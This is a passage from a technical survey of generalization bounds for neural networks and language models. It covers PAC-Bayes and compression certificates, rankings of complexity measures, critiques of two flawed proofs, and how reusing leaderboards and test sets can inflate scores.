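No predictor can have a mean squared error below σ². Under suitable conditions, the shortest weight vector that fits the data has length of about |w*| + σ√(n/E|x|²), where w* is the true weight vector. Substituting this for B gives approximately

(σ + |w*| · √(E|x|²/n))²,

which approaches σ² if E|x|² is small enough relative to n. The bound thus explains *benign overfitting*, in which a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts almost as well as possible.

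The length of the weights grows roughly as √n here too, yet the bound is tight, so growing norms don't by themselves make a bound loose. The constant in front matters more, since a proof that was off by a factor of 2 would give 2σ² and miss the effect. Koehler and colleagues get the right constant by assuming Gaussian data, and they leave other distributions open.

Bartlett and Long show why some such assumption may be necessary. They consider the same shortest-weights method and any bound that is computed only from the learned predictor, n and δ, holds for a broad family of distributions, and does not get much worse when n grows a little. They prove that for some ordinary distributions, the method's error above the best possible shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, while the bound often stays above a fixed constant.

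The proof compares two situations. In one, inputs never repeat, and the noise that the predictor has memorized adds little to its error. In the other, inputs come from a finite list not much longer than the training set, so test inputs often repeat training inputs, and the predictor reproduces the noise it memorized on them. Bartlett and Long arrange the labels so that the learned predictors have the same distribution in both situations. A bound that depends only on the predictor must hold in the second situation, where the error is higher, so it is loose in the first.

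Koehler and colleagues see no contradiction with their result, because their bound relies on the training error being zero. The Gaussian assumption also excludes the finite list.

### Ranking networks by their complexity

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested empirically which complexity measures rise and fall with the actual gap between training and test error. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared more than 40 measures. Their main analysis, on CIFAR-10, covered all 2,187 combinations of three choices for each of seven settings, such as depth, width, learning rate and batch size. They trained the networks to the same low loss so that a measure couldn't predict the gap just by reflecting how well each network fit the training data.

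They scored each measure by how often it ranked pairs of networks correctly. A score of 1 means that the network with the higher complexity always had the larger gap, 0 is no better than chance, and −1 means the order was always reversed. Because a measure can score well by tracking a single influential setting, they also computed a controlled score, which compares networks that differ in only one setting and averages the results over the seven settings.

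| Measure | Score over all pairs | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The spectral measure had separated true from random labels very well, but it put only about 23% of pairs of networks in the right order, which is worse than chance. The most successful measures are based on *sharpness*, meaning how easily small changes to the weights raise the training error. They are closely related to PAC-Bayes bounds.

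The controlled score helps identify measures that score well over all pairs merely by tracking one property of the networks, such as depth. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure based only on depth, and otherwise random, would score 0.36 over all pairs, almost as high as the path norm. Its controlled score would be only 0.11.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to the averaging because it hides failures, such as when a theory predicts the effect of depth correctly in most networks but backward in the rest. They instead graded each of 24 measures by its worst case, using 1.6 million pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of house numbers. The networks in each pair differed in one respect, such as depth or the size of the training set.

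Each of the 24 measures got the direction of the change in the gap wrong every time for at least one change of settings. Most measures handled changes in the size of the training set well, but some based on Frobenius norms rose with more data, mainly in small, shallow networks. This agrees with what Nagarajan and Kolter had found. Width was hard to test because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between widths showed a difference in the gap that stood out from random variation.

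Judging measures by their worst case is strict, and some PAC-Bayes measures did well over large parts of the range. But a strict test is appropriate for someone who wants to use a measure on a new network, because they don't know in advance whether the measure will fail on it.

Even a measure that ranked networks perfectly wouldn't show whether a network's error is 2% or 20%, because multiplying the measure by a million leaves the ranking unchanged. To convert the measure into an error rate, the developer would have to calibrate it on other networks whose errors she had measured with test data. She would then have to assume that her own network follows the same pattern, and no theorem bounds the probability δ that this assumption fails.

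A measure can also track the error without influencing it. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a linear classifier with the shortest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. A valid bound on its error grows with the length of those weights, even though rescaling them after training changes no prediction. The length reflects how hard the data were to separate, and is informative only if the training method stays the same.

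### A limit on every measure of this type

Gastpar and colleagues prove a limit that applies even to complexity measures nobody has thought of yet. They consider every way of estimating the true error from the training set, the trained network and the hypothesis class. If the class has a large VC dimension d and the training set has at most d/2 examples, any such estimate must sometimes be wrong by about 12.5 percentage points or more.

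The reason is easiest to see with two training procedures, in the setting used earlier to show that the VC bound's complexity term is unavoidable. In that setting, the class can label d pictures in every possible way, coin flips determine the true labels, and the training set has n = d/2 examples.

- The first procedure has a favorite network, which it returns whenever that network fits the training data. By luck, the favorite is right about all d pictures, so its true error is 0.
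- The second procedure picks at random among all the networks that fit the training data. As before, its true error is about 25% or more.

Given the labels in the sample, all labelings of the other pictures are equally likely, so the training data don't help distinguish the first procedure, whose favorite labeling happens to be right, from the second, which chooses at random. An estimate of 12.5% is off by at least 12.5 points in both cases, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. A valid upper bound must hold for the second procedure, so it is about 25 points too high for the first. If n is much smaller than d, the unavoidable error of the estimate rises to about 25 points.

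The result does not depend on one contrived distribution. Gastpar and colleagues show that an estimator that does well for the lucky procedures must fail for roughly half of all combinations of fitting procedure and labeling. They think the theorem covers VC, Rademacher, spectral-norm and path-norm bounds, as well as some PAC-Bayes and compression bounds, when applied to large networks, though they acknowledge that others may disagree about which bounds it covers.

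A bound that takes the training algorithm into account can still be loose. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns some part of a rich enough class well, no bound for that algorithm can be tight across all distributions. Their example uses parity functions, which report whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that returns one has a true error of either 0 or 50%. If the learner is biased toward some parity functions, it does well when the true function is one of them. But with too few examples, it can fit the data perfectly even when the true function is not one of them, and the developer can't reliably tell whether it is.

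These results show that a bound needs an assumption to be tight, but they do not show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network trained on photographs. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating which distributions the bound is meant for or what the algorithm is unable to learn. Koehler and colleagues do the former by assuming Gaussian data. The theorem does not apply to test-set bounds because they use new labeled examples.

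### What buys independence from the architecture?

Some recent bounds seem to avoid the main obstacle because they don't grow with the size of the network, but they can depend on specific training settings. Nagarajan and Kolter note, for example, that strong width-independent bounds for two-layer ReLU networks relied on a carefully chosen small learning rate, a large batch size or both.

*Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks* (Bapu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that depends on neither depth nor width. It applies when there are no more training examples than input coordinates, which for MNIST means at most 784 images, and when no layer is wider than the one before it. The network must also have particular weights, which the paper writes down directly rather than finding by training. The first layer fits the training labels with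 a linear formula, and every later layer just passes the result on. The later layers therefore each have a spectral norm of 1, so the product of their norms is 1 however many there are, and the bound does not depend on depth.

The bound is the average, over the test examples, of the squared distance to the closest training example, where distance combines the difference in label with the difference in input after the first layer. Computing it requires the test labels. Anyone who has those can compute the network's test error directly, and the bound can't be smaller than that error. The bound also covers only the squared error on those test examples, so extending the result to new data would still require a test-set bound. Neither the bound nor a direct measurement of test error requires the training and test data to come from the same distribution.

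Bapu and colleagues tried the bound on MNIST with 20 test images and between 20 and 200 training images. On average, the bound was 1.22 times the measured test error for the constructed networks and 34.5 times for networks trained in the ordinary way from random starting weights. The weights of the ordinarily trained networks do not have the special form, so the bound again includes the norms of their later layers.

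## How close do the best bounds from training data come to the true error?

The tightest bounds from training data let the developer state in advance which networks she expects training to produce. Langford's weather rule is a small example, in which "no rain" gets a tenth of δ before the data come in. If training returns a network close to one she expected, the complexity term is small, even if the hypothesis class is enormous. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to continuous weights.

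### The PAC-Bayes bound, term by term

Before seeing the training pictures, the developer fixes a probability distribution P over networks, the *prior*. Training produces a second distribution Q, the *posterior*, which may depend on the pictures in any way. Her predictor draws a new network from Q for every picture it labels. David McAllester proved the first bounds of this type in the 1990s. Bazinet and colleagues give a later version, which for error rates reads

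true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / 2n ),

for every Q at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

- Both errors are averages over the networks that Q produces.
- KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks h drawn from Q. It is zero if training leaves the prior unchanged, and it grows as Q concentrates on networks that P considered unlikely.
- ln(2√n/δ) covers the risk of an unlucky sample. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, it is about 9.1.

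If Q equals P, the margin for 50,000 pictures is just under 1 percentage point. If KL(Q‖P) is 5,000, the margin is 22 points.

The proof replaces an average over Q, which depends on the data, with an average over P, which doesn't.

1. For any function φ of the network, the average of φ under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^φ under P. This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula.
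2. Let φ be n times the coin divergence KL(training error‖true error) from the test-set proof. For any network fixed in advance, the mean of e^φ over training sets is at most 2√n.
3. The developer chose P without the pictures, so the same limit applies to the average under P. By Markov's inequality, that average exceeds 2√n/δ for at most a fraction δ of training sets.
4. For all other training sets, the average of φ under Q is therefore at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ). The coin divergence is convex and at least twice the squared difference between the errors, which gives the formula.

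Step 3 fails if P depends on the pictures used in the bound.

Priors for neural networks usually give each weight a normal distribution around its random starting value. Moving the center of a weight's distribution by one standard deviation adds 0.5 to KL(Q‖P). Keeping the center fixed but making the standard deviation ten times smaller adds 1.8. Doing that for a million weights would add 1.8 million, which is far too much for a useful bound from 50,000 pictures. A useful bound therefore requires a network that tolerates a lot of noise in most of its weights, which is why the sharpness measures of the previous section are closely related to PAC-Bayes bounds.

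### Describing a network in b bits

The developer can also use the bound without randomization. If Q puts all its probability on one network h, then KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)), so she only needs a prior that gives h a reasonable probability.

She can get such a prior from a file format. Suppose she decides in advance how to write networks as strings of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. She can then give each network the prior probability 2^(−b), where b is the length of its string, because these probabilities add up to at most 1. (If the strings don't mark their own ends, encoding the length adds about 2 ln b to the cost.) Giving each network this share of δ in the union bound leads to the *compression bound*, also known as the Occam bound:

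true error ≤ training error + √( ( b ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / 2n ).

Here b ln 2 replaces the VC term, d ln(2en/d). A network with millions of weights can have a small b if it can be reconstructed from a short file.

Suppose the cat network compresses to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. Then b ln 2 is 5,545, and with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05 the gap is at most √(5,548/100,000), or 23.6 points. If the compressed network makes no mistakes on the training pictures, a sharper argument bounds its true error below 10.5%.

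| File size | b | Limit on the gap | Ceiling with no training mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bytes | 800 | 7.5 points | 1.1% |
| 1,000 bytes | 8,000 | 23.6 points | 10.5% |
| 10,000 bytes | 80,000 | 74 points | 67% |
| 40 million bytes (every weight in full) | 320 million | 4,700 points | 100% |

*(n = 50,000, δ = 0.05)*

The bound on the gap between training error and true error falls below 100 percentage points only if the file storing the network has fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example, or about 18,000 bytes for 50,000 images.

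### Bounds on MNIST since 2017

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed what they believed were the first nonvacuous bounds for trained networks with more parameters than training examples. They divided the MNIST digits into two groups, 0–4 and 5–9, and trained ordinary networks on 55,000 images. Starting from the trained weights, they used gradient descent to find a distribution Q over weights that made the PAC-Bayes bound small. The search could add noise to any weight where doing so barely raised the training error. They centered the prior on the random starting weights, chose its width from a fixed list, and used a union bound to account for that choice.

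For a network with 471,000 parameters, KL(Q‖P) was 5,144, equivalent to a description length of about 7,400 bits. The bound was 16.1%, and the randomized network's measured error was 3.4%. Across six architectures with up to 2.4 million parameters, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, growing much more slowly than network size. When the labels were random, KL(Q‖P) rose to 201,131 and the bound became vacuous, as expected.

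The 16.1% bound applies to the average error of networks drawn from Q. At least half of those networks must therefore have an error of at most about 32%, but the bound does not cover the original network, whose measured error was 1.8%.

Wenda Zhou and colleagues (2019) used compression and reported nonvacuous bounds on MNIST and at the scale of ImageNet, but the bounds were still loose. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the bound for a compressed LeNet-5 on MNIST as about 46%, with a test error of about 1%.

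Sanae Lotfi and colleagues (2022) reduced the bound on LeNet-5's error to 11.6%. They restricted training to a small number of random directions in the space of weights, then rounded and encoded the distance moved along each one. The encoding doesn't need to include the directions, because anyone can regenerate them from a random seed. The same method gave bounds of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% on CIFAR-100, where random guessing is wrong 99% of the time.

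The largest improvement came from a better prior. María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) obtained an error bound of about 2.3% for a randomized network on MNIST with a test error of about 1.4%.

### Priors learned from data

The prior must be independent of the data used in the bound, but it may depend on other data. The developer can therefore split her training set, train a network on the first part, and center the prior on that network. She can then train further on all the data, but she must compute n and the training error in the bound from the second part only. The 2.3% result was obtained this way.

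The second part of the data is then close to being a test set. Suppose the developer trains on 40,000 pictures, centers the prior on the result and doesn't train further. KL(Q‖P) is then zero, and the remaining 10,000 pictures are held out. The PAC-Bayes margin is 2.0 points, larger than the Hoeffding test-set bound's 1.2 points because the PAC-Bayes formula contains ln(2√n/δ) instead of ln(1/δ).

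In practice, training is often close to this extreme. To compute a PAC-Bayes bound for CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues first trained a ResNet18 on 60% or 70% of the training set. The rest of the training produced an average KL(Q‖P) of 1.62 nats, or just over two bits. The randomized network had a test error of 11.3%, and the bound was 14.0%. The network learned almost everything in the first stage, which adds nothing to the KL term.

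Their compression bounds show the same pattern. After training on half of the CIFAR-10 training set, they trained a small compressed correction to the network. A correction of about 30 bytes gave the best bound, and they note that the network improved only marginally, "if at all", after the first stage.

These bounds are valid, and they differ from test-set bounds because the second part of the data can still influence the final network. But a tight bound obtained this way is weak evidence that PAC-Bayes theory explains generalization. Most of the generalization happened in the first stage, and the bound confirms it on pictures left out of that stage.

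### Language models

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, so the bounds don't apply to it directly. To limit it, Lotfi and colleagues (2024) mixed the model's probabilities with a small share of uniform guessing. If that share is 1 in 1,000 and there are 32,000 possible tokens, the loss can't exceed about 17.3, compared with 10.4 for uniform guessing alone. The range of the loss, here 17.3, then multiplies the square root in the bound.

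*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* treats whole documents as the independent examples. Its compression method, SubLoRA, allows only simple changes to each weight matrix and describes them with a few numbers. A second paper from the same group, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counts tokens instead of documents, which makes n far larger.

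An invented example shows how much it helps to count tokens instead of documents. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, each rounded to 2 bits, and is trained on 2 trillion tokens in documents of 1,000 tokens each. If n is the number of documents, the compression bound allows a gap of about 85, which is vacuous. If n is the number of tokens, the gap is at most 2.7, which could be informative, since guessing gives a loss of 10.4.

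Tokens in the same document aren't independent, so the second bound covers only the average loss on a new next token in each context from the training text. Bounding the loss on new documents requires another argument.

Than and Phan (2025) point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* that the bounds in both papers cover modified versions of models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA2. Rounding a model's weights may change its behavior only slightly, but heavier compression can make the model much worse.

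Marc Finzi and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, replace the worst-case range of the loss with a measure of how much the loss actually varies. They consider models of increasing size with a constant number of parameters per training token. In larger models, the loss varies less and rounding increases it less, so the bounds become tighter.

Training in a single pass also lets the developer use the training data as test data. Each batch of documents is new to the model before the update, so the model's loss on it is a test result. Averaging these losses is called progressive validation, which Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and John Langford analyzed in 1999. For a loss between 0 and 1, adding about 0.12 percentage points to the average over the last million independent examples gives a 95% upper bound, whatever the size of the model. The bound applies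 to a model picked at random from the versions that existed during that stretch, which may differ slightly from the final one. It doesn't hold if documents repeat, because the model would already have trained on them.

Bazinet and colleagues computed bounds for two unmodified language models on a simpler task, classifying Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. They used the Huber loss, which is at most 0.18 here. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059, while GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 and a bound of 0.152. By the usual Huber formula, a model that always gave both answers a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.08. This is below the GPT-2 bound, so that bound is of little use by this measure. However, they also report bounds below 50% on the error rate of both models.

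### Carrying a bound over to the original network

To certify these models without modifying them, Bazinet and colleagues used stand-ins. The original network can be wrong about a picture only if the stand-in is wrong about it or the two networks disagree. So

true error of the original ≤ true error of the stand-in + probability that they disagree.

The developer can bound the first term with any of the methods above. She can estimate the second by applying the exact test-set bound to pictures that neither network has seen. These pictures don't need labels, because she only has to check whether the two networks disagree.

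They applied this to the same two networks as the norm-based bound, with test errors of 0.50% on MNIST and 5.84% on CIFAR-10.

| Bound used for the stand-in | Ceiling for the original, MNIST | Ceiling for the original, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset of the training data | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compression after pretraining | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| PAC-Bayes after pretraining | 4.83% | 28.13% |

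*(99% confidence)*

The results in the first row come from training the stand-in on a random subset of the labeled data and testing it on the rest, which the paper acknowledges is a test-set bound. Pick-To-Learn also trains on a subset, but it chooses the examples by looking at the data, so its bound must allow for all the subsets it could have chosen. If it chooses 500 of 50,000 examples, the bound is about 17 percentage points above the error on the other 49,500. If the developer instead picks the 500 at random beforehand, the bound is only about half a point above that error.

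The method can give a more accurate network a higher error bound. On CIFAR-10, the PAC-Bayes stand-in had a bound of 14.0%, while the original network had a bound of 28.1%, even though its test error was about half the stand-in's. An image that the original classifies correctly and the stand-in gets wrong raises the original's bound twice, once as an error by the stand-in and once as a disagreement between the two networks.

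The CIFAR-10 experiment used about 9,000 held-out pictures to measure disagreement, ignoring their labels. If the original network's error on these pictures was close to its test error, a test-set bound using the labels would have been about 6.4% at the same confidence. The method therefore makes sense mainly when unlabeled pictures are plentiful and labels are expensive.

Göring and colleagues use a stand-in that needs almost no design. They divide the training set into five parts and train a network on four of them. For each picture in the fifth, they find the most similar training pictures, as measured by the network's last hidden layer, and take a majority vote of their labels. The final bound adds together limits on three quantities:

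- how often this vote is wrong on the fifth part;
- how often the vote disagrees with the network trained on the other four parts;
- how often that network disagrees with the final one, trained on all the data, on unlabeled test pictures.

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the measured rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. With their margins, they gave a bound of 12.4%, compared with a test error of 4.3%. The final network uses every training label, which is an advantage over an ordinary split. But the guarantee still comes from labels held out from the first network, and Göring and colleagues place their analysis in the tradition of hold-out methods.

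The majority vote also makes the bound looser. The developer could test the first network directly on the fifth part. Its error there can't exceed the sum of the first two rates, so this test would give a bound at least as tight, with one margin instead of two.

The vote is more useful for explanation. When Göring and colleagues widened a ResNet-18 step by step, the vote's error kept falling, while the temporary rise in test error known as double descent appeared in the disagreement between the vote and the network. This suggests that the hidden layers were already separating the categories well but the final layer was making poor use of that separation.

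Their most striking figure is a 23.1% bound on the ImageNet error of a majority vote based on DINOv2, an image network that others had already trained. They used 40,000 labeled ImageNet pictures for the vote and about 10,000 more to test it, so this is again a test-set bound. It holds only if the test pictures played no part in training DINOv2.

### Bounds that a lookup table would satisfy

Two other recent papers report small bounds that use no held-out labels. Both bounds would also be small for a lookup table of the training data, so neither can be valid as stated.

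Than and Phan divide the space of images into 200 regions and count the training images in each. Their upper bound on the true error is the training error plus an amount that depends on these counts and a few constants. They computed it for 30 networks trained on ImageNet. With randomly placed regions, the bound is 46.8% for a ResNet-152 with a training error of 10.1% and a test error of 21.7%.

In their results, the bound is the training error plus 36.65 points for all 30 networks. The added amount doesn't depend on the network, the labels or the training method. A table that stored every ImageNet training picture would have no training errors, so its bound would be 36.65%, but its true error would be about 99.9%.

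The same failure can occur with real networks. The Inception V3 that Zhang and colleagues trained on random ImageNet labels had a training error of 4.8%. The images and counts are the same as before, so the formula would put the true error below about 41.5%, but no network can have an error below 99.9% when the labels of new pictures are random.

The mistake is in the proof that the training error in each region is close to the true error there. The proof replaces the trained network with a fixed one, treats the training images as fresh draws for it, and then averages over possible networks. But once we know which network training returned, the training images are not fresh draws, because they determined that network. The lookup tables built from Monday's and Tuesday's pictures illustrated the same error.

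The argument would work for a network chosen without using the sample, but then the simpler test-set bound applies. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the Hoeffding margin of that bound is about half a percentage point. For their best results, Than and Phan use the validation images to place the regions. This reduces the added amount to about 26.5 percentage points for most of the networks, but it doesn't fix the proof.

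Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, takes the more promising approach of placing the prior on the distribution of the data instead of on the weights. Drawing a random data distribution and training a network on it then gives a random network. By the *data processing inequality*, KL(Q‖P) for the networks is at most the corresponding divergence for the data distributions, which doesn't depend on the number of weights.

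This part of the argument is correct, but the larger divergence is infinite. The prior on data is a Dirichlet process with a smooth base distribution, so it has zero probability of putting weight on the exact training images, whereas the posterior always does. Vashishtha avoids this by dividing the data space into 256 cells and computing the divergence between the cell probabilities. But ignoring differences within the cells can only lower the divergence. The cell version and KL(Q‖P) for the networks are both smaller than the same infinite quantity, so neither bounds the other.

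Vashishtha's bound for a convolutional network with 4.2 million parameters on MNIST is 8.78%, and the network's test error is 0.82%. For all six networks in the experiment, the bound is the training error plus 8.70 points. A training method that memorized the images would have zero training error, so the same formula would give it a bound of 8.70%, but its true error would be about 90%.

A valid penalty can ignore the labels, as Rademacher complexity does, but it must then reflect what the training method could have fitted, and neither of these penalties does.

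### The certificates beside test-set bounds

| Source | Data and predictor | Measured error | Bound | Test-set bound | Uses held-out labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST in two groups, randomized network | 3.4% | 16.1% | 3.7% | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | MNIST, compressed LeNet-5 | about 1% | about 46% | 1.2% | No |
| Lotfi and colleagues (2022) | MNIST, compressed LeNet-5 | about 1% | 11.6% | 1.2% | No |
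| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, randomized network | about 1.4% | about 2.3% | 1.6% | Partly, through the prior |
| Bazinet and colleagues, PAC-Bayes | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 5.8% | 28.1% | 6.2% | Partly, through the prior |
| Bazinet and colleagues, random subset | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 5.8% | 17.4% | 6.2% | Yes |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.6% | Yes |
| Göring and colleagues | ImageNet, majority vote with DINOv2 | 20.9% | 23.1% | 21.6% | Yes |
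| Than and Phan | ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 46.8%, proof invalid | 22.0% | No |
| Vashishtha | MNIST, large convolutional network | 0.8% | 8.8%, proof invalid | 1.0% | No |

*(The test-set bounds are exact binomial ceilings at 95% confidence, calculated from the measured errors. They assume 10,000 test pictures, or 50,000 for ResNet-152. The other bounds have confidence levels of 95% to 99%. Using 99% throughout would raise most of the test-set bounds by less than 0.2 points, and the one for DINOv2 by about 0.3.)*

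Test-set bounds do better in this comparison partly because these datasets come with thousands of labeled test images. PAC-Bayes bounds are most likely to compare well when the developer has too few examples to set any aside for testing.

Suppose a practitioner has 30 examples. If she trains on 15 and the classifier makes no mistakes on the other 15, the exact test-set bound on its true error is 18.1%. If she instead uses all 30 for both training and a PAC-Bayes bound, and the randomized classifier makes no training mistakes, the sharp form of that bound is below 18.1% only if KL(Q‖P) is less than 0.6 nats. That is under one bit, so the prior P would have to be nearly right before she saw any data.

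This agrees with the small-data experiments of Foong and colleagues (2021), in which the sharpest test-set bounds were tighter than the PAC-Bayes bounds. PAC-Bayes can still give the tighter bound if the test set is tiny. With only five test examples and no mistakes, the exact test-set bound on the error is about 45%. A PAC-Bayes bound from all 30 examples, with no training mistakes, is lower if KL(Q‖P) is below about 12.5.

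## What happens when test examples are reused, leaked or correlated?

The test-set bound was usually the tightest in these comparisons. But its proof assumes that the m test results are like independent coin flips and that the developer chose the classifier without using them. In practice, developers adjust a model after seeing its score, train on text that contains the test questions, or count closely related test items as independent. Each of these can make the bound too low.

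### An attack with random classifiers

The union bound corrects for picking the best of k models, but only if the developer fixes all k before seeing any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack that violates this condition. On the 10,000 test pictures of cats, it works as follows.

1. The developer writes 1,000 classifiers that label every picture by a fixed random rule. Each has a true error of 50%.
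2. She gets their test errors. By luck, about half of them are below 50%.
3. She keeps those and combines them by majority vote.

The classifiers she keeps beat 50% on the test set by only about 0.4 points on average. These small advantages add up in the vote, so the combined classifier has a test error of about 43%. It still does no better than chance on new pictures, so its true error is 50%. The union bound for 1,001 models gives an upper limit of 45% on the true error, which is too low.

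The correct count is 2^1000 rather than 1,001, because she could have kept any subset of the 1,000 and the final classifier depends on which she kept. With that number in the union bound, the margin is 18.7 points and the ceiling is about 62%, which is valid but not much use.

The number of classifiers that the union bound must cover grows even faster if a developer redesigns her model after every score. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) points out that an error count on m pictures can take m + 1 values, so she may arrive at any of (m + 1)^(k−1) classifiers in round k. After 20 scores on 10,000 pictures, the union bound needs a margin of 9.7 points, compared with 1.7 points for 21 models fixed in advance.

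Developers can make the same mistake by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 input variables, all pure noise. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then classified examples by a vote of the best 500. This classifier was right on over 63% of the held-out examples, though no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

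### Limiting what the scores reveal

A developer who learns less from each query can reach fewer classifiers. The remedies therefore restrict the feedback instead of the number of models.

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, Thresholdout, gives the analyst full access to the training set but lets her query the held-out set only through the algorithm. For each classifier she submits, the algorithm does the following:

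1. It compares the classifier's training error with its held-out error.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, it returns the training error. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
3. Otherwise it returns the held-out error plus noise, and deducts one from a budget B. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise makes the procedure *differentially private*, meaning that replacing any one held-out example barely changes the probabilities of the answers. The analyst therefore can't learn enough about particular examples to fit them. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them overfit.

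The theorem's constants are a serious drawback. For 1,000 queries, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of ten, it requires about 69 million held-out examples, whereas a fresh test set for every query would require about 2 million in total. Dwork and colleagues don't intend these values for direct use. Their simulation used much less cautious settings, which the theorem doesn't cover, and Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting with 10,000 held-out examples.

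Their other method, SparseValidate, needs no noise. It gives only yes-or-no answers, such as whether a classifier has failed a check, and stops answering after B failures. If the developer submits up to 1,000 classifiers and the limit is ten failures, fewer than 10^27 different classifiers could be submitted across all possible sequences of answers. The union bound over all of them gives a margin of 5.7 points on 10,000 pictures.

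Blum and Hardt's Ladder is designed for competitions, where a leaderboard needs to show only each team's best result. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by at least a fixed step η, and rounds the score to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so there can be at most about 1/η improvements. A list of the rounds in which the score improved, along with the new scores, describes everything a participant has learned from the leaderboard. Because this list is short, there are few possible histories to include in the union bound.

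| Feedback from the test set | Order of the worst-case error |
|---|---|
| None until all k models are fixed | √( ln k / m ) |
| Every score | √( k / m ) |
| Thresholdout with budget B | √( √B · ln k / m ) |
| Ladder | ( ln(km) / m )^(1/3) |

*(Ignoring constants and some logarithms.)*

With 10,000 test pictures and the best choice of step size η, the proof of the Ladder's guarantee implies with 95% confidence that its score is within about 16 percentage points of the best submission's true error after 1,000 submissions, and within about 19 points after a million. These margins are too wide for a certificate, but they hold against any strategy. In a simulation with 4,000 labels, a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size showed only a small bias under the attack, while the error reported by an ordinary leaderboard kept falling. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition,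 this version produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary method.

The Ladder's protection depends on the participant seeing only the best score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant holds M accounts, the test set must be about M times as large. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) finds that reporting several criteria at once, as modern benchmarks often do, also weakens the protection. In its attacks on four language-model benchmarks, the attacker saw either new records in the overall score or every result that no earlier submission had beaten on all tasks. The second kind of feedback, which is more detailed, inflated scores further and put the wrong model first more often.

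AI agents that improve themselves may reuse one benchmark to decide whether to keep each change. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes telling the agent only whether each change passed and dividing δ among the possible decision histories. An exact binomial test then remains valid at every step.

### How much overfitting does reuse cause in practice?

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a natural experiment on test-set reuse. It splits each test set into a public part, which determines the scores participants see during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winner. If participants overfit to the public part, their private scores should be worse than their public ones.

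Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of overfitting from test-set reuse. In the 34 competitions that scored accuracy, most of the average differences were between −2 and +2 percentage points and roughly symmetric around zero. Five competitions had larger differences, but these had very small test sets or didn't split their data properly. One of them had about 4,000 test items that came from only seven people.

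Some overfitting probably occurred, because the differences were often larger than a random split would produce, especially among the top 10% of submissions. But in the competitions with the most submissions, one of which had over 35,000, the difference was only about 1 point even for the top 10%. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately chose training settings by test score, which is against the usual rules. They trained 36,000 models, picking the best of 30 random settings each time. Compared with choosing on separate validation data, this raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on RTE, a small language dataset. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the top model did not change on any of the five datasets.

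This is reassuring about a common practice, but it doesn't test methods that learn from earlier scores, which Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge could overfit more. Random search picks all 30 settings without using any scores, so the ordinary union bound applies. On 10,000 examples, that bound would allow a gap of 1.8 percentage points between test error and true error.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why the worst case seldom occurs, and more than one may be right.

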